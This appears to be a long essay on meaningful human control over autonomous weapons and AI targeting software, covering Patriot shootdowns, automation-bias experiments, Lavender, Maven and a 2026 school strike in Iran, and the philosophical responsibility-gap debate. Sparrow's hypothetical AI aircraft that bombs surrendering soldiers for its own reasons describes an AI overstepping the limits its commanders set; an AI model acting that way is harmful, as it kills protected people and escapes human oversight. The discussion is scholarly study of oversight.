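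Defenders of a richer notion can reply that the repairs work only because someone has chosen the right powers to add. The technician could be given much more causal control without improving anything. If she could set the angle of each dive to a hundredth of a degree and the moment of impact to a thousandth of a second, she would have millions of new options, none of which concerned whom the munitions should kill. A camera helps the button operator because it shows her things that count for or against firing, such as children on a bus. To work out how much information and time an operator needs, and which options, we must already have some idea of what reasons she should respond to and what she has to understand.

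Two people can also have the same power over a weapon and not be equally answerable for what it does. Suppose two operators each have a camera, plenty of time and a working abort switch. One sees the bus and lets the attack go ahead because she doesn't care. The other sees it and wants to stop the attack, but someone has secretly drugged her and she cannot bring herself to act. The switch would have worked for either operator, yet we would blame the first and largely excuse the second.

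Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about people under the influence of potent drugs, phobias or neurological disorders. An agoraphobic may recognise that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but stay indoors out of fear. They say he has causal control, because his mind causes his behaviour, but lacks the "rational control" that grounds moral responsibility. They base their own account on guidance control, a philosophical theory of what responsibility requires.

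A more awkward response is that some of the operators lack knowledge rather than control. Philosophers often treat the two as separate conditions for responsibility. If someone has filled a sugar bowl with arsenic, a host who sweetens a guest's tea from it has full control of the spoon but doesn't know she is poisoning the guest. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a related distinction, dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The button operator and the misinformed commander could then have enough control but too little knowledge.

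Distinguishing causal control from knowledge helps identify the right remedy. A commander who has been relying on a false manual needs a better manual, and a second abort switch would not help her. But if she needs knowledge as well, then causal control alone is insufficient. Adding knowledge is not enough either, because the drugged operator has causal control and all the knowledge she needs, but lacks the capacity to respond to reasons. Whether to call the combination of all three "control" is largely a question of wording.

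### Must someone be able to stop the weapon?

Even if causal control is not enough, it might still be necessary at the moment of attack. Some torpedoes have no guidance wire. Once a submarine fires one, it runs for several minutes and finds its own way to the ship the crew chose, and the crew can neither steer it nor call it back.

Horowitz and Scharre hold that people still have effective control over torpedoes and the other weapons they discuss, including "fire and forget" weapons that nobody can recall, because trained operators understand how the weapon will behave in a given environment and what its limits are. They give a similar account of the automatic systems that at least 30 countries had by 2015 for defending ships, vehicles and bases against sudden attack. People control these by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the system, and switching it off if it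 is no longer appropriate, without having to press a button for each target.

This argument relies partly on what armed forces already accept. Horowitz and Scharre think a definition of meaningful human control won't be practical if it rules out weapons used today without controversy. But governments might tolerate torpedoes because few civilians are near a warship in battle, whether or not the crew is in control when the torpedo strikes.

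Ordinary cases of responsibility provide a better reason. Someone who posts a box of poisoned chocolates may be asleep when the victim eats one, and by then she cannot get the parcel back. Nobody would accept her loss of control as an excuse. She had the power to decide when she posted the box, knew what the poison would do, and intended the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that morally relevant control does not require a person to be close in space or time to the effects of her act. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise holds that moral responsibility can remain in place without direct and constant operational control. Others, however, insist on a human decision shortly before each attack.

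The poisoner had causal control when she posted the parcel, and the submarine's crew had it when they fired. Control still seems to require that someone had an earlier opportunity to make a difference. A strike that nobody could ever have prevented would be more like a landslide than an attack that someone controlled.

The commander with the loitering munition has more causal control after launch than the submarine's crew, since she can abort until the final dive. Yet her control over the strike seems more doubtful than theirs. The crew chose a particular ship and had a good idea where it would be a few minutes later, whereas she chose a category of vehicle, and the longer the munition searches, the less she can rely on her reconnaissance to know who is on the road. Roff and Moyes require a person to start the process "while the contextual information they are acting upon is still relevant",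 which is much easier with a torpedo than with a two-hour search.

Roff and Moyes also want some means of timely intervention. But they allow another system or process to intervene instead of a human, and say "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A munition that switched itself off when it lost radio contact might therefore meet this condition even though no person could stop it.

Suppose the enemy jams the commander's radio after an hour and the munition keeps searching. If meaningful control required causal control at the moment of attack, she would lose meaningful control as soon as the radio was jammed, whatever precautions she had taken. Otherwise, whether she has meaningful control depends on what she knew and did beforehand, such as whether she expected jamming and chose an area where a late strike would still be acceptable.

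An abort switch is still valuable because circumstances can change, and the duty to take precautions may then require the commander to call off the attack. But she can use the switch this way only if she learns of the change in time. If all she receives is a signal that the munition is still flying, she can stop the attack at any moment but has no more basis for doing so than the person watching the light bulb.

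## What incidents and experiments show about people who supervise automated weapons

The supervisor with four seconds to veto an attack and the commander with the false manual are hypothetical, but soldiers have been in positions much like theirs. The evidence comes from accident inquiries, experiments and reporting on recent wars, and its quality varies a good deal.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

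The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, which makes it an autonomous weapon, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

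The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed it coming directly at them. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and launched a missile in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

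The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little information about the wider airspace. The ministry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to this isolation, since people launched the missile.

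The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and had spent little time on false alarms. The board still considered the crew fully trained, although FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained. The crew could have refused to fire, but almost everything they could see gave them a reason to fire.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by trying to add a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, the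 first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the F-18's pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

The human step that commanders had added as a safeguard therefore set off the attack. The officer had causal control, since nothing would have fired without the order, but did not know, or had forgotten, that it amounted to an order to fire. An army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

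Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. He argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who seldom control a system directly are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

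Hawley had warned the army about these problems in 1992, which makes his analysis more credible but also makes him less than a neutral witness. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more emphasis on flaws in software development and procurement, which better-trained crews would still have faced. Two accidents also cannot show how often Patriot crews catch a mistake. Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements, which is an alarming proportion but a very small sample.

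### Do people defer to a machine?

Critics of military AI often worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

The newest large experiment found an aversion to AI recommendations. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.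 The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence that they approve strikes carefully, because someone can trust a machine less than a colleague and still trust both too much, and because the participants' mistakes could not kill anyone.

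Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether people follow wrong advice by giving 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task with a correct answer. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A teammate then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Together with a control condition without advice, these variations made nine conditions.

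In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials. A comparison group of 702 young, university-educated civilians did so in 9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

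Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single academy and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of their practice answers right against 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and it may be sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice.

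Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. They analysed 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. That would include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and keeping an answer the AI has confirmed does not show distrust.

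The civilians came from an earlier experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after hearing from the algorithm about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also recognise its limits. However, the differences are modest, and the percentages include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people rely on AI rather than how often it misleads them.

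The evidence from other studies is also mixed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in two simulations. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. By contrast, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. But few people would describe themselves as blind followers, so their behaviour is better evidence than their own accounts of it.

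People may defer to a machine about what they are looking at but resist its judgment about whether a strike is worth the harm. This would fit most of these results, but none of the experiments was designed to test it. Shereshevsky thinks future research should look for the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Lavender is Israeli software that helps intelligence staff identify suspected fighters in Gaza. Prompt Media (2026), a Romanian news outlet, points out that Lavender, like Habsora, only recommends targets and is not an autonomous weapon.

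The Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the best-known account of Lavender in April 2024, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. *Black Box Warfare* gives the most striking claims from such reports in a passage that a reader quoted on the security expert Schneier's blog, in *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to the passage, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators approved its suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds".

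The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, write that the claim that operators approved targets within seconds was probably wrong. They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders had decided to require.

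Outsiders cannot check how typical the officers' experience was, though the officers may well have been telling the truth and had obvious reasons to remain anonymous. If it was typical, the approvals meant very little, because nobody can examine the intelligence behind a name in twenty seconds. If Kahn and colleagues are right, much depended on an earlier decision about how certain the intelligence had to be. A commander would then have made a deliberate choice about the risk of error, even if the person who approved each name contributed little.

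### AI-supported targeting in Iran

There is better evidence that the United States used AI on a large scale in the war against Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it combines several kinds of intelligence, ranks targets by importance and recommends weapons.

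O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the joint campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reported that the US administration claimed 11,000 American strikes by the 32nd day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, and he adds that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

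The number of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each one, since staff may have prepared a target years earlier. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, which is roughly four minutes per target at ten hours a day. But Sankar has a product to sell, and he was talking about planning strikes rather than approving them. Kahn and colleagues give a more modest example from before the war. With Maven, a US Army corps needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

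Shereshevsky sees a danger in this speed even if every approval is careful and lawful. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Armed forces have often refrained from attacking lawful targets, partly because they lacked the capacity, and he fears that software will remove this restraint. He presents this as theory and leaves open whether a bitter urban war would be much less destructive without such software.

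Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. They think officials have paid too little attention to such software, wrongly presuming that it leaves human judgement intact. In their view, its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a tool not linked to the military's target database, which still listed the building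 as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that human analysts had missed the school and that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) summarises later accounts of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Those accounts also blame outdated intelligence, along with rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. None of these reports establishes that software independently chose the school.

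In any of these versions, people could have removed the school from the list but did not. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They would then have been in much the same position as the commander with the false manual. This could also have happened with a paper list. Albergotti suggests that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

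### When people overrule the machine

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If they had accepted the system's identification, the passengers would have lived. Ding argues that software and procurement flaws also contributed, so the crew's stress may not be the whole explanation.

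Operators therefore need to be able to tell when a machine is wrong, and an operator who overrules it may still lack that ability. Armed forces can address this through design and training. More detailed information changed how the Israeli participants treated the machine's recommendations. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. After 2003 the US Army began teaching Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests, particularly when events depart from the script.

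More accurate machines can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Close supervision can also be dangerous. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to control each interception, and he supports a high level of automation in that situation.

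The F-18 case shows that a human step in an attack can involve no real decision to fire, because the officer who took it did not know it would launch a missile. The Tornado and Minab cases show that people can also make a real decision with little chance of getting it right. The evidence does not establish that people usually approve attacks without making a real decision, and in the experiment that most closely imitated real targeting, soldiers were more sceptical of the machine than of their colleagues. We cannot tell from these inquiries, experiments and reports how often operators in a war reject what a machine proposes, or how often they are right to do so.

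## The argument from the responsibility gap

After the Patriot shootdowns and the strike on the Minab school, investigators could at least look for someone who had fired, given an order or left a database uncorrected. Some philosophers expect autonomous weapons to cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, however thorough the inquiry. They call this a responsibility gap, and to avoid it, many of them ask for more than causal control.

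### Machines that learn

The argument began with civilian machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets this condition. The operator learns from it what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that.

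Learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not write the rule that kept the lift away and could not have predicted it. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Engineers also cannot work out what a neural network has learned by inspecting its internal numbers, and can only test how it behaves. Matthias does not think statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not establish who is responsible when one fails.

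He did not want to ban such machines, which he thought society could no longer do without. He also noted that we already accept some losses for which nobody is responsible. For example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, may lose it in a hole through no fault of her own, and society bears the loss.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. An army could freeze a weapon's software before issuing it, so that commanders used the same version that testers had examined. That would remove one source of surprise, though tests never cover every situation a weapon might encounter. Miller argues that even the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out using them under some restricted conditions.

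### The surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine has not malfunctioned and acts with full knowledge and for a reason of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

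The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. The more a machine learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their grown children do after leaving home.

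Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. But if a weapon chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, so punishing her would hold her responsible for decisions she did not control.

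The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to matter enough that we would feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He thought no existing or planned weapon came close to meeting this condition. If one ever did, sending it to war in place of soldiers would achieve little, since its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

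He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their adult commanders do not control them, but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow thinks it matters that someone is responsible, because killing enemies without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible. Sparrow accepts that individual accidents will happen for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons with which this is the typical result.

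The argument therefore needs four claims: first, that responsibility requires control and foresight; second, that the programmer, the commander and the machine each lack something it requires; third, that nobody else is a suitable candidate; and fourth, that it is wrong to fight with weapons whose killings typically leave no one responsible. If all four are true, using such weapons is wrong. A government cannot put this right by declaring the commander responsible, because that would be unjust to her.

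Even if the argument succeeds, it covers fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow writes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The commander's loitering munition does not act for reasons of its own, so if it destroys an ambulance, the commander cannot use Sparrow's argument as an excuse.

### What a commander accepts at launch

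Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think that Kony and those of his adult lieutenants who took part are clearly responsible for the people those children killed. This does not depend on Kony's cruelty, because people who delegate a task to someone not yet competent to do it are responsible for the result. For example, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets her go out alone is negligent even if the journey was a good idea.

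This is a good reply when the people deploying the weapon know, or should know, that it is not competent. It works less well when careful testers have wrongly told a commander that the weapon will spare soldiers who surrender, because she then has good reason to think it competent when she delegates the task to it. But others may be responsible for such a failure, and Sparrow's short list of candidates omits most of them. Simpson and Müller add senior officers, politicians and regulators. Schieman replies to Sparrow that responsibility in war is shared anyway, and Miller looks to collective and institutional responsibility.

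The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the commander can be responsible even under a strict definition of control. Suppose she orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets while out of contact. He concedes that she does not control whether it bombs a particular target, because in very similar circumstances the same order might have led it to another target or to none. But she does control whether the people in the region face this danger, since without her order the weapon would bomb nothing.

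Himmelreich thinks that control over the risk is enough to make the commander answerable. He imagines a killer who holds two captives and operates a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The commander has better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

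Himmelreich shows that "I didn't choose that target" is a poor excuse, but his standard for control is easy to meet. A commander who releases a hundred munitions over a city for a week also controls whether the risk exists. She differs from a careful commander in how much she knew about the danger and whether she had good enough reason to impose it. Himmelreich thinks commanders can foresee mistakes, since everyone knows no weapon is perfect, and that they must find out more when more is at stake. But a commander can know that something might go wrong without knowing that her weapon cannot recognise an ambulance.

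### Who may be exposed to a weapon's failures?

Simpson and Müller propose dividing responsibility among everyone involved, based on how engineers treat bridges. A bridge has a "tolerance level", which is the reliability it ought to have, given its cost, its usefulness and the harm its collapse would do. The regulator sets the standard, the engineer builds to it, and drivers keep to the posted weight limit. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons and the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge, nobody may be to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

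For a weapon, the standard would include how reliably it must spare civilians. Simpson and Müller mention, purely as an illustration, a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Officials, manufacturers and commanders would each be to blame for deaths caused by their own failures to set the standard, meet it or keep to the conditions of use. No one would be to blame if they had all done their part and the weapon still killed a civilian.

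They therefore accept that a gap in blame is possible. They disagree with Sparrow about whether the gap makes the weapon wrong, which they think depends on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose between policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
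|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but F seems unfair because it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G, because the soldiers they replace would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less than they do from human troops. They require that the risk to those civilians be both lower than an all-human force would pose and as low as technology allows.

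These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Simpson and Müller want a policy that is justifiable to each person at risk, but a weapon that is safer for civilians on average may be more dangerous for some of them. A farmer whose tractor looks like an armoured vehicle to an infrared sensor may have been safer with soldiers, who would recognise a tractor, so for him the weapon is more like policy F. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per strike can also kill more civilians overall if it leads to many more strikes, as Shereshevsky fears targeting software will. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and they do not claim to have shown that using them is permissible all things considered.

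*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* gives a more radical reply, that the gap rests on a confusion. It objects to the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine really decides, it should be responsible, and if it does not, its behaviour results from decisions that people made. Sparrow could answer that children make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But Simpson and Müller point out that when children act on an adult's orders, we usually have no trouble finding someone to blame.

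If genuine gaps are rare, Sparrow's case for renouncing these weapons is weak, because he allows for occasional deaths that are nobody's fault. His case would be stronger if armies deployed weapons that often behaved in ways nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Even then, whoever decided to use a weapon known to behave like that could clearly be blamed for the decision.

### Blame without control

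A government can also fail in the opposite way, by holding someone with very little control responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, operators took much of the blame for failures that the design of automated systems had helped cause.

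In a responsibility gap, nobody has enough control and nobody is responsible. In a moral crumple zone, the operator also lacks enough control, but people blame her anyway. A government may create a crumple zone while trying to close a responsibility gap. Suppose officials worry that no one will answer for the mistakes of an automatic air-defence gun, so they put a supervisor beside it, give her four seconds to veto each shot, and write into the regulations that she is responsible. This makes the gun hardly any safer, but an inquiry can now blame the supervisor for its mistakes.

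Crootof expected the operator who merely pushes a button to become a scapegoat. Something similar may have happened after the loss of the F-18, when an army board recommended a reprimand even though the army's own training and procedures had contributed to the loss. The operator nearest the machine may still deserve some of the blame. She is a crumple zone only if her control was slight compared with the blame she received.

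Sparrow saw that requiring human approval might not close the responsibility gap. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks each aircraft on the display as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the label is wrong, it is doubtful whether we can hold him responsible for the result. Sparrow also expected armed forces to eventually stop requiring human approval, because people would be too slow for the fighting and the enemy would attack the communication links.

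### Four kinds of responsibility

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that may be missing, and they think Matthias was writing about only one, culpability.

- Culpability means deserving blame or punishment for what happened.
- Moral accountability means being able and obliged to explain one's reasons to other people, such as those one has harmed.
- Public accountability means that officials must explain their decisions to a body that can judge them, such as a court or a parliament.
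- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens.

If the loitering munition destroys an ambulance even though the commander, the testers and the manufacturer all took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The commander can still tell the families why she launched it and what she did to protect civilians, but she may be unable to explain why it struck an ambulance if she does not understand the software. The defence ministry can tell parliament why it bought the munition, unless its contract with the manufacturer keeps the test results secret.

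Suppose instead that the engineers assumed the army would test the munition on ambulances, the army assumed the engineers had done so, and the commander assumed that somebody had. A simple test might have prevented the deaths, but nobody took responsibility for the problem. This is a gap in active responsibility rather than culpability, because an inquiry may later find plenty of people to blame.

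Himmelreich's argument is mainly about accountability, since he shows that a commander must explain the risks she takes even when she is not to blame. Simpson and Müller can tolerate a gap in culpability because their scheme relies heavily on active responsibility, with officials setting standards and engineers meeting them in advance. If they fail to do this, the scheme gives civilians no protection. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use autonomous weapons as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. He thinks competition with China and the fear of being too slow make this more likely.

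These gaps need different remedies. A right to compensation, for instance, would help the families but wouldn't tell them why the ambulance was hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that people can delegate decisions to machines and remain responsible for them if designers and armed forces plan for this. They would require, among other things, that at least one person understand the system and her own responsibility for it.

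### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms caused by autonomous machines are nobody's fault, and we can blame the rest on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed them to happen. They think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a "control gap". Such a machine has causal control over what it does, but it doesn't imitate guidance control as well as it should. Guidance control is the kind a responsible person has when she acts on good reasons.

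Their claim that blame can always be correctly assigned may be too optimistic. When hundreds of people each contribute a little to a weapon, an inquiry may never discover whose mistake mattered, and no single mistake may have been serious enough to deserve much blame. But their point about control does not depend on this claim. When a commander knowingly fires an indiscriminate rocket into a town, there is no responsibility gap, but the residents are still unprotected.

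Meaningful control would therefore matter even if we could always find the right person to blame, because blame comes after the attack, and people also want control to prevent wrongful attacks. To prevent them, we have to ask not only who launched the weapon and who will answer for it, but also whether the weapon's behaviour would change when there is a good reason not to strike, such as when the vehicle on the road is an ambulance.

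## The tracking condition: a weapon must respond to human moral reasons

The tracking condition is the first half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control. It requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant facts and the relevant human moral reasons. A munition that would hit a vehicle whether it was a tank or an ambulance fails the condition, even when the vehicle is a tank. The condition combines an older idea about what makes people responsible for their actions with another about what it takes to know something.

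### Responsibility in a world of causes

Determinism is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together make everything that happens later inevitable. If it is true, the causes of a murder were in place long before the murderer was born, and it is hard to see how she could have acted freely. Compatibilism is the view that free will is compatible with determinism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compatibilism*, 2004). Philosophers usually treat free will as necessary for responsibility, so compatibilists generally also think that people can be responsible for acts determined in this way.

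Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider libertarianism and free-will scepticism a poor basis for a theory about machines. Libertarians about free will believe that people are responsible because they have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. No machine has that power, so a libertarian may conclude that handing a decision to a machine always removes human responsibility for it. Free-will sceptics believe that nobody is ever responsible, so in their view a commander would be no more responsible than a natural disaster.

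A libertarian could reply that the commander uses her special power when she launches the munition, and that this is enough, so the point about libertarians is not decisive. But whoever is right about free will, compatibilism has the practical advantage of directing attention to differences that courts and armies can investigate, such as whether a driver was sober or drugged. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general dispute.

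They also pass over the older compatibilism of Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people are free when they do what they want and nothing stands in their way. This is close to causal control and has a similar weakness. Someone who is hallucinating may do what she wants with nothing in her way, yet few of us would say she acts freely. Many modern compatibilists add that a person must be able to respond to reasons to act freely.

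### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the account of control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the control a person exercises in what she actually does from the power to do something else.

A driving-school car with two sets of controls illustrates the difference. A learner wants to turn right at a junction, and does. Her instructor also wants to go right and would take over if she tried anything else, but he never touches the controls. The car would go right whatever she did, so she lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, the power both to do something and to refrain from it. She still has guidance control, because she steers the car to the right for her own reasons. If she cut off a cyclist while turning, she could hardly excuse herself by saying that the car was bound to turn right.

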